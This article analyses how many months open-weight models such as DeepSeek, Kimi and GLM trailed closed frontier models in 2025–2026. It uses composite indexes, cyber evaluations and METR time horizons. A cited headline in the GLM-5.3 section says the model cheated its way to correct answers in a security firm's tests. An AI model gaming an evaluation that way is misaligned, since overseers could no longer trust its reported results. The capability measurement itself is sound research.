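OpenAI announced o3 a month before R1 came out, reporting 96.7% on AIME 2024 and 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, 17 and 16 points above R1's scores. Customers couldn't use o3 until April 2025, so in January R1 was close to the best released models but well behind o3. Open developers took longer to match o3 than o1, since DeepSeek-V3.2 was still just short of o3 on the ECI seven and a half months after o3's release.

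## The general gap since DeepSeek-R1

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after the first closed model to score as high. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. Both figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses the same index for each, so by this measure the newest leading open model is closer to the frontier than R1 was. Open models fell further behind during 2025 and made up ground in 2026, but newer and harder tests show less of a recovery.

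### Falling back in 2025

Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, was the first disappointment, since it still scored below o1-preview on the ECI. Cloutier and colleagues write that it soon "squashed" the momentum R1 had given open models.

Chinese companies took the lead among open developers. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April and Moonshot released Kimi K2 on 11 July. Kimi K2 then topped the open models in LMArena's user votes, ahead of Qwen3 and DeepSeek's May update of R1. Models from Google, OpenAI and xAI still ranked above all three, according to Silicon UK's *China AI Models Top Open-Source Rankings* (2025).

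OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August, the same week as GPT-5. In CAISI's tests, gpt-oss scored 43% on software repair, compared with 63% for GPT-5, and 71% on expert-level science, compared with 87%. OpenAI could build a better model than gpt-oss, so the gap reflects which model it chose to release openly.

In September 2025, CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, comparing R1, the May update of R1, and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks. V3.1 and GPT-5 both came out in August, so these results show a gap in scores at nearly the same date, which CAISI did not convert into a lag in months.

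Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of Kimi K2, on 6 November. By Moonshot's own figures, which Mint's *What is Kimi AI?* reports, it beat GPT-5 on Humanity's Last Exam by 44.9% to 41.7%, and on a test of web research by 60.2% to 54.9%. CAISI used other tests and called the model only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. These are some of its scores, in per cent:

| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
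|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025, competition maths | 93.1 | 86.2 | 91.8 | 82.2 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025, competition maths | 84.3 | 77.6 | 91.9 | 66.7 |
| GPQA, expert-level science | 83.8 | 79.3 | 86.9 | 78.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 56.2 | 54.8 | 63.0 | 66.7 |

CAISI gave no lag for Kimi K2 Thinking either, but the model's scores allow a rough estimate. It scored slightly higher on SMT 2025 than GPT-5, then three months old, so its lag in that kind of mathematics was at most about three months. On software repair it scored ten points below Claude Opus 4, then five and a half months old, so it was further behind than that in programming.

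DeepSeek-V3.2 followed on 1 December, still just short of o3. That month the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months and said it had narrowed over the previous two years. The institute attributed this range to "external data", so it isn't a separate measurement. Clark reports that open models were six to ten months behind on the institute's own cyber tests through most of 2025.

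### The releases of 2026

Z.ai more than doubled the size of its flagship with GLM-5 in February 2026. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that the model took first place among open models on the Artificial Analysis index. Three more large open models came out within a week in April. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) scores Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro at 54 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52, compared with 60 for GPT-5.5.

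The leading open model had scored only 22 a year earlier, according to a letter by Mozilla's chief technology officer quoted in Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). The rise from 22 to 54 doesn't show how much open models caught up, because closed models also improved over that year.

The table lists the main releases for which someone has identified a closed model at the same level. Lags are measured in months, up to the day the open weights came out.

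| Open model | Weights released | Closed model at that level | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | o1-preview | 4.3 | Raschka |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | o1-preview | 8.5 | Cloutier and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | o3, not quite reached | over 7.5 | Epoch AI's index |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 | Cloutier and colleagues |
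| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 | yaroslavvb |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | GPT-5 | about 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 | CAISI; Cloutier and colleagues |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | GPT-5.5, judging by the date | 3.1 | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.1 | Raschka |
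| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 5.7 | Raschka |

Other strong open models came out in the second half of the year. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 leads open models on cyber skills, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares it with the closed frontier. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro led the open models on the Artificial Analysis index in September. The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 the same week Moonshot released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

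Estimates of Kimi K3's lag vary the most. K3 beat Claude Fable 5, released seven weeks before K3's weights, on the composite score that Cloutier and colleagues use for agentic tasks, but they still prefer Fable for their own daily work. Moonshot itself said that K3's overall performance trailed both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thought K3 was at least four months behind and probably six, and expected it to do better on benchmarks than in practice.

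K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model, and thezvi attributes many of its gains to that size. Moonshot probably can't make another such jump soon. A preliminary, unofficial ECI score put K3 exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. K3 may therefore reflect the progress expected of Chinese models by July 2026 rather than a sudden acceleration.

### Two tests of GLM-5.2

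GLM-5.2 is the best case for comparing methods because three groups matched it to a closed model. CAISI found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Cloutier and colleagues found that it outperformed GPT-5.2, although they tested only agentic tasks. On the Artificial Analysis index, it scored level with GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months old. A six-month lag seems better supported because two different sets of tests point to GPT-5.2.

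Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. On CAISI's private PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, while Opus 4.8 scored 61% and the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 favorable conditions on the mathematics tests by using a prompt from Z.ai. Without it, the scores were 5–10% lower.

CAISI's estimates put open models about eight months behind the frontier in April, with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and about six months behind in June, with GLM-5.2. The underlying scores don't show such a clear improvement. CAISI's July assessment gives results for both models on eight tests, and on seven of these they score within about two points of each other. GLM-5.2 is clearly higher only on the eighth, a set of hacking challenges.

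The tests had also changed. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 include a new test of writing software exploits but omit ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that was one of the three tests on which V4 Pro had trailed furthest. These changes may account for part of the apparent gain.

### The Artificial Analysis series

The clearest downward trend is in yaroslavvb's series. It includes an open model only if it scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index than every open model before it, which leaves 23 of the 324 models tracked. The lag falls from 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3, which matched Claude 3 Opus, to between about 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026.

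yaroslavvb mentions several weaknesses. The series applies one version of the index, 4.1, to models of every age, so models from 2023 score close to the bottom, where their order is partly noise. A small model called Solar Mini came out ahead of Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B, for example, so yaroslavvb removed it by hand. These problems mostly affect the early part of the series, but the 9.8-month peak also depends on how today's tests rank two models from 2024.

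Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended a similar trend line until it reached zero on the date in the title. Dborin, a founder of the company Doubleword, offered this partly as a joke and explained why he doubted it. Raschka happened to publish his figures on 3 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, while Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

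Raschka instead used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, because the tests in the company's main index change between versions. His measurements are recent enough to include closed models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. On this index, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in July 2024, a week more than Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. The lag was 130 days for R1 and 95 days for Kimi K3, so it did not decline steadily across these flagships.

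### Why the series disagree

Placed next to each other, the series look like this (in months):

| Series | Early value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb: one composite index | 9.8 (December 2024) | 3.4 (June 2026) |
| Dborin: average of lags on 18 separate tests | just under 5 | just under 5 (June 2026) |
| Raschka: one composite index | 4.3 (January 2025) | 2.1 (November 2026) |
| Cloutier and colleagues: different tests for each era | 8.5 (May 2025) | 6 (June 2026) |
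| CAISI: item response theory | about 8 (April 2026) | about 6 (June 2026) |

The study of 17 public and private benchmarks goes the other way, with its shortest lag in January 2025 and longer ones since.

Some of the disagreement comes from where the trend starts. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 less than a month apart, from the same base model, but V3 was 9.8 months behind on the main index and R1 was only 4.3 months behind on the Progress Index. Reasoning training apparently removed more than half of the lag at once, at least on the kind of tests that Artificial Analysis uses. The lag therefore falls steeply in a trend that starts with V3 but much less in one that starts with R1, where it could even rise if later open models did worse on the chosen tests.

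The trend also depends on how test results are combined. Using Artificial Analysis' data for both measures, Dborin found that the lag on the headline index shrank from the summer of 2024 onwards, while the average of the lags on 18 individual tests stayed almost completely flat.

An invented example with two tests shows how this can happen:

| Model | Science | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
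| Closed, January | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Closed, April | 56 | 40 | 48 |
| Closed, July | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Open, October | 50 | 58 | 54 |

The open model's average of 54 is higher than that of April's closed model, so its lag on the composite is three months, counted from July. The lag is also three months on coding alone, but nine on science, because a closed model had already reached 50 in January. These two lags average six months, twice the composite lag. Coding scores rose much faster than science scores, so a follower that concentrates on coding can gain enough points to hide a long science lag in the composite. Dborin notes that much of the models' total improvement has been in coding.

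Revisions to the index have changed the point gap. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Kimi K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5, at about a third of the cost per task. In September, it moved to version 4.3 of the index, which uses a different set of tests. K3 then scored 44, nine points behind the newly released Claude Fable 5.1 at 53.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also fell further behind the leader. At launch it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Artificial Analysis then rebuilt the index so that, according to PYMNTS, laboratories cannot train on most of the test. By late November, K3.1 Pro was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2.

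New closed models probably account for part of both increases, but the pattern fits the theory that open models look best on tests their developers have had time to prepare for. If that's right, the lag on a composite index will tend to look shortest just before the index is revised.

A lag of one month may also mean a larger difference in capability than it used to. thezvi accepts that K3 trailed by fewer months than earlier Chinese models, but adds that "the months are denser now". When the frontier improves faster, the lag in months can shrink while the gap in points stays the same.

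Late in the year some observers expected the lag to grow again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* mentions a forecast that Chinese models could trail by nine months if tighter American controls on renting chips and stronger defences against distillation work. Raschka's figures from the following week show no such gap for Moonshot, though controls introduced that autumn would hardly have affected a model released in early November.

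### Closed models that few people can use

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview before it released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, so the measured frontier excludes Mythos Preview.

Leaving out Mythos Preview makes little difference to a measure of general ability but more to a measure of cyber ability. In CAISI's results, Mythos Preview scored 80% on PortBench, almost twice GLM-5.2's score, but GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On software repair, Mythos Preview led Claude Opus 4.8 by less than three points. Its clearest advantage was in writing software exploits, where it scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%.

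The delay has a larger effect on the dates. Cloutier and colleagues consider the possibility that Mythos finished training in mid-February, 114 days before Fable's release. Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, reached Claude Fable 5's level 175 days after that release. If Mythos was already at that level in February, and Amazon released Ergo as soon as it was ready, the lag between the finished models was 289 days, or nine and a half months.

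Cloutier and colleagues discuss the delay to answer the objection that longer safety testing at closed laboratories makes recent lags look too short. OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model, almost twice the delay assumed for Mythos. Judging by these two examples, longer waiting times can't explain why lags are shorter than they were for GPT-4.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, beginning with selected organisations on 3 September 2026, and the general version refuses advanced cyber requests. Because different customers got different versions at different times, the date at which a closed model "reached" a capability is ambiguous. This ambiguity makes almost no difference to Kimi K3.1 Pro's overall lag of 64 days, which is counted from Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

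### Open weights that arrive late, changed or not at all

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available through its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights for 27 July, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) confirms that Moonshot later released the weights with a technical report. K3's lag on Raschka's index would be 84 days instead of 95 if counted from 16 July.

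The research firm RedMonk found that such delays have grown longer overall and that commercial considerations have increasingly replaced safety reviews as the reason, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, took 96 days to publish those of Llama 3.1, and never released those of Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model.

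The downloadable model may also differ from the one people first tested. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training of the open version of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's internal test of finding software vulnerabilities, the original hosted version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the open version 81.0%. Their general scores may hardly differ, but a lag calculated from the hosted version's results doesn't strictly apply to the open one.

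Other developers have stopped releasing the weights of their best models. Meta switched its flagship line from Llama to the closed Muse models. When Kimi K3.1 Pro launched, Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, two points behind the leader, while the best model with available weights was 12 points behind. If Meta had released the weights of Muse Wonder Full, open models would have trailed the leader by only two points.

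Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed, then published the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8-Max under a licence that restricts commercial use. Its newer Qwen 4 is available only through an API. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. If so, the longer lag would reflect a real delay in the models themselves.

Even when the weights are available, few people can run the largest models. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that in Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. People who want to run a model on their own hardware face a longer lag than any figure in the tables above.

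## The gap on agentic and long-running tasks

When Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November 2025, it was at most about three months behind the best closed models in competition mathematics. It was more than eight months behind on METR's software tasks, some of which take a skilled person eight hours or more. Results like these are the basis for a common claim that open models keep up on short questions but fall behind on tasks with many steps. Most independent tests support the claim, but the extra lag is often only two or three months, and part of it may be due to the tests' subjects rather than their length.

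A wide gap in scores on long tasks doesn't by itself mean a long lag. Suppose a task has 32 steps and one failed step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task in 72% of its attempts, while an agent at 97% completes it in only 38%. The two would score almost the same on a test of single steps. But an older closed model with 97% accuracy per step would also have completed the task 38% of the time. Compounding errors therefore widen the gap in points without changing the lag in months. The lag grows only if open models are worse at long tasks than the closed models they match on short ones.

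### GLM-5.2 on short and long tests

In its July 2026 assessment, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on answering questions (the first four rows below) and on working with tools over many steps (the last three). The last two columns show each closed model's odds of success divided by GLM-5.2's, so 2 means twice the odds.

| Test | GLM-5.2 (%) | Claude Opus 4.8 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) | Opus 4.8's relative odds | GPT-5.5's relative odds |
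|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| PUMaC 2024, maths | 95.5 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| SMT 2025, maths | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repair | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| CTF-Archive, hacking challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| ExploitBench, writing exploits | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

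(The table omits a third maths contest, where GPT-5.5 got every answer right and its odds would be infinite.)

On the short tests, neither closed model has more than twice GLM-5.2's odds of success, and Claude Opus 4.8 is behind GLM-5.2 on two of the four. On the long tests, both closed models are always ahead, and GPT-5.5's advantage is larger still on the private PortBench, at about five times the odds. Scores on the short tests are close partly because of saturation. FrontierScience is less saturated, with both closed models below 80%, but GLM-5.2 is still only about five points behind, and each score has a standard error of about three points.

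The long tests differ from the short ones in subject as well as length. Two of the three long tests in the table are about hacking, and on the third, software repair, GPT-5.5's advantage is no larger than on the short tests. CAISI also rated GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old, while its overall capabilities matched those of a six-month-old model. GLM-5.2's lag was therefore shorter in cybersecurity than overall, despite the large point gaps on the hacking tests. This is probably because closed models improved so fast at these tasks in the spring of 2026 that a lag of a few months meant a gap of many points. AISI counts the gains of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, among the largest it has seen.

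### Seventy narrow tasks and one simulated network

AISI compared the two task lengths more directly in its own July 2026 study. It first ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific cyber skill. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight require an expert with at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

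At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both lags were shorter than the six to ten months AISI found in unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

The long test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, so its lag was nearly seven months instead of four. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was already behind the cyber frontier then. DeepSeek's lag was therefore probably longer than seven months, although AISI's overall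 finding is four to seven months.

AISI treats this second comparison as weaker evidence because AISI has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, though results on its other networks were broadly consistent. GLM-5.2's extra lag also depends on which of two adjacent models in a short list it matches. Matching Anthropic's Opus 4.5 (released November 2025) instead of Opus 4.6 (February 2026) adds 2.4 months.

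GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Clark takes the wider gap as a sign that open models generalise less well than closed ones. A missing skill would also fit the result, because the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed. A model can therefore seem bad at long tasks just because the hardest steps come last.

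### Kimi K3's two reputations

A day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) also reviewed the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published and found K3 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and ahead of Fable 5 on 12.

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint cyber assessment, in which K3 did much worse, a week after the announcement. The 76% in the first row comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

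| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score (%) | 24 | 32 | 76 |
| ExploitBench tasks solved at the highest level, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones, out of 10 | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The two institutes did not convert these gaps into months. K3's single complete run could support either a short lag or a long one. It showed that K3 could complete the network, as four publicly released closed models already had, but K3 did so far less reliably than the best of them.

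The assessment was preliminary. Because of how K3 was hosted, the institutes ran only a few tests, and K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do, so the comparison covers what the closed laboratories have built rather than what most people can use. Differences of a few points mean little, since GLM-5.2 scores 24% on ExploitBench here and 21% in CAISI's report from the same month.

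### Three lags for GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company planned to hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened safety controls. CAISI rated it the most cyber-capable open model in a 17 September assessment cited in Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

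Epoch AI's Cyber ECI is a separate version of its index that combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits. In October 2026, Barry reported that GLM-5.3 scored where closed models had been six to seven months earlier. That lag is longer than Epoch AI's four-month average for general capability.

Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months, counted back from August, gives a date of about February 2026. GLM-5.2 had already matched closed models from February in AISI's narrow tasks and CAISI's cyber rating. The unchanged date more likely reflects a large advance in closed models after February than a lack of progress at Z.ai over two months. On the Cyber ECI, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, so an open model could improve a great deal on February's closed models and still fall well short of April's.

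Two other tests of GLM-5.3 gave results on either side of Epoch AI's. The security firm Irregular ran the model on 13 scenarios, each with several dependent stages, and it completed three at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model, but that closed models had begun the same progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GPT-5.2 was the first closed model at that level, the lag was more than eight months.

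Anthropic's own tests put GLM-5.3 much closer. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that it fully succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. The difference is small enough to be chance, and the result implies a lag of less than five months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was arguing that the release was dangerous, so it had a reason to stress GLM-5.3's capability, but also a reason not to make its own model look easy to match.

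GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on one measure but still trailed the newest closed models. In the UK-US assessment a month earlier, the leading American models solved about half of the ExploitBench tasks at the highest level, while GLM-5.3's rate in Anthropic's tests was 12%. The setups differed, so the exact ratio means little, but a gap this large is hard to explain by setup alone.

### METR's time horizons

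METR times skilled professionals on most of its tasks, which cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a logistic curve to each model's results to estimate the model's chance of success on a task of any length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is the time a person would need, not how long the model works.

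METR estimated Kimi K2 Thinking's time horizon at just under an hour, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, 8.4 months before Kimi K2 Thinking came out. At an 80% success rate, Kimi's horizon was about 15 minutes. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* advertises that the model can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help. That claim is compatible with a short time horizon, because a model can work through hundreds of steps and still not complete the task.

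Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, is the last open model in METR's log, whose entries run to May 2026. The log has no comparable figure for Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro or GLM-5.2. METR has limited capacity and doesn't promise to test every model. For an open model, it also has to find a suitable host.

Comparing Kimi's old figure with the horizons of 2026 closed models would be misleading because METR has changed its tasks. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, but they may still be enough to estimate the lag of an open model with a shorter horizon.

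A forum user, louismegatron, reanalysed METR's older data and argued that Chinese models could match their Western rivals by trying each task twice, and would still cost less. If a model has a chance *p* of completing a task, its chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At *p* = 50%, a second attempt raises the chance to 75%.

Retrying helps less if the model keeps failing the same tasks. METR found that on tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed ones, a second attempt would raise its overall success rate only from 50% to 58%. Someone also has to identify the successful attempt, which is easy if a program can test the result but much harder for a report or a design.

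### Where open models do better than the claim predicts

Open models have kept up better on some long tasks. On the agentic tasks that Cloutier and colleagues used, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 matched closed models from late 2025 within about five to six months. That lag is about the same as Epoch AI's general average when ties don't count.

GLM-5.3 did better still on FrontierSWE, an independent test of difficult software projects. The news site KrASIA reported that it ranked second, behind Claude Fable 5, while GLM-5.2 ranked fifth. If the ranking covers the main closed models, none had reached GLM-5.3's level before Fable 5 came out on 9 June, about two and a half months before GLM-5.3's weights were due. But the ranking doesn't show the size of the gaps, and GLM-5.3's average position across the test was 4.5, compared with 2.9 for Fable 5.

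Open models can also have a long lag on a task with hardly any steps. Epoch AI tested whether models could reason about 60 photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. The top score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind. The test requires visual and spatial reasoning but no tools or long plan, so the lag must have another cause.

These results don't establish how open models compare at computer use, where an agent operates ordinary programs through the screen. CAISI's capability tests of GLM-5.2 don't include computer use, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber study. Skill with a command line may not transfer to computer use, particularly if open models are also weaker at interpreting images.

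### Why followers might do worse on long tasks

Token limits probably explain little of AISI's result. When AISI used its full set of 96 narrow tasks and raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, each open model still matched the same closed ones. GLM-5.2 also seems to have stalled on the simulated network because of an obstacle rather than a shortage of tokens. Kimi K3's case is less clear, because the published runs stop at 100 million tokens, and a model that writes more at each step reaches the limit sooner.

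Comparing models at an equal token limit also leaves out price. At AISI's estimated prices, one run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $85, which would pay for almost two runs with GLM-5.2 or about 70 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Cheap attempts help most when a model succeeds occasionally. At K3's rate of one complete run in ten, ten more attempts would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one success. More attempts would not help a model that always stops at the same step.

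Poor elicitation may matter more. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for example by adjusting its instructions and tools. AISI didn't optimise its setup for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. Even a slight underestimate could matter. If GLM-5.2 ranked one place higher, level with Opus 4.6 instead of Opus 4.5, its lag on the long test would be the same as on the narrow tasks.

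Weak surrounding software can lower a particular score, but it seems unlikely to hold open models back for long, because they can use tools made for closed ones. GLM-5.3 placed second on FrontierSWE while running in Claude Code, which Anthropic built. METR chooses the software for each model after a trial on a small set of practice tasks, which should reduce the effect of weak software on its results but may not remove it.

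For Kimi K3, The Decoder suggests a cause that applies only to cybersecurity. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, as a White House adviser alleged, those answers would have included little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. K3 could then be strong at general work but weak at exploits. This fits the scores but remains speculation, and it wouldn't explain why open models also trail on PortBench, an ordinary programming test.

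Closed laboratories may also learn more from paying customers, whose sessions can show where long tasks go wrong. Open developers get less of this feedback because people who run a downloaded model themselves send no data back. Most of the leading open developers also sell access to their models, so they get some. No one has published a measurement of how much it helps.

The best-supported explanation is that open models have had less reinforcement learning on realistic tasks. R1, for example, had little such training on software engineering. By November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) saw Kimi K2 Thinking as part of a trend in which reinforcement learning was driving gains on long tasks that use tools.

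The clearest comparison is between GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2. Z.ai says they have the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training", in an announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai went from fifth to second on FrontierSWE in about two months. On an internal Anthropic benchmark, according to Kumari, GLM-5.3 fully solved 4% of 100 tasks on which GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved none. If Z.ai's account is accurate, GLM-5.2's base model could already support much better agentic work but needed further training. A developer that can pay for suitable practice tasks may therefore be able to make up part of the lag without another pretraining run.

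## How far rival closed laboratories trailed the leader

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all keep the weights of their best models private, so the time one takes to match another doesn't depend on anyone's decision to release weights. This makes them a useful comparison group for open developers. The lag between these closed laboratories fell from nearly a year for GPT-4 to between three and five and a half months for o1-preview, o1 and GPT-5. This suggests that DeepSeek being a quicker follower than Meta is not the only reason open models have caught up faster since 2024.

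### Four OpenAI models and the rivals that matched them

The scores below come from the edition of the ECI that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026. A rival has caught up when its best estimate equals or exceeds the leader's. A month is 30.4 days.

| Leading model | ECI | First closed rival at that level | ECI | Days | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | 126.19 | Claude 3 Opus, 29 February 2024 | 126.51 | 352 | 11.6 |
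| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | 135.77 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 21 January 2025 | 136.19 | 131 | 4.3 |
| o1, 17 December 2024 | 142.67 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | 144.63 | 98 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 153.06 | 103 | 3.4 |

Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points, but a tie would have been enough. The more important question is whether an earlier rival had already drawn level. The closest in the table is Anthropic's Claude Instant, from August 2023, at 121.07. It scores higher than Claude 2, which Anthropic sold as its stronger model, so the scores from that year are evidently noisy. GPT-4's 90% interval, 120.8 to 130.1, just includes Claude Instant's score, so the data can't quite exclude a tie after five months, though a five-point deficit makes one unlikely. Google's Gemini Ultra 1.0, which came out three weeks before Claude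 3 Opus, has no score in the table. If it matched GPT-4, the lag was 10.9 months.

**o1-preview.** Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 0.4 points higher than o1-preview, but this wasn't a clear lead because both scores have intervals at least seven points wide. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first closed rival clearly ahead. It scored 141.80 and came out on 24 February 2025, 165 days (5.4 months) after o1-preview. xAI had announced Grok 3, which scored 139.07, a week earlier, but developers couldn't use it through an API until April.

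The longer figure seems fairer, because o1-preview wasn't quite the best model available when it was released. OpenAI released the smaller o1-mini on the same date, and it scores 136.64, just above Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. But Google published a first version of Flash Thinking on 19 December 2024, only 3.2 months after o1-preview. The score in the table is for the January version, so it's unclear whether the first one was already as good.

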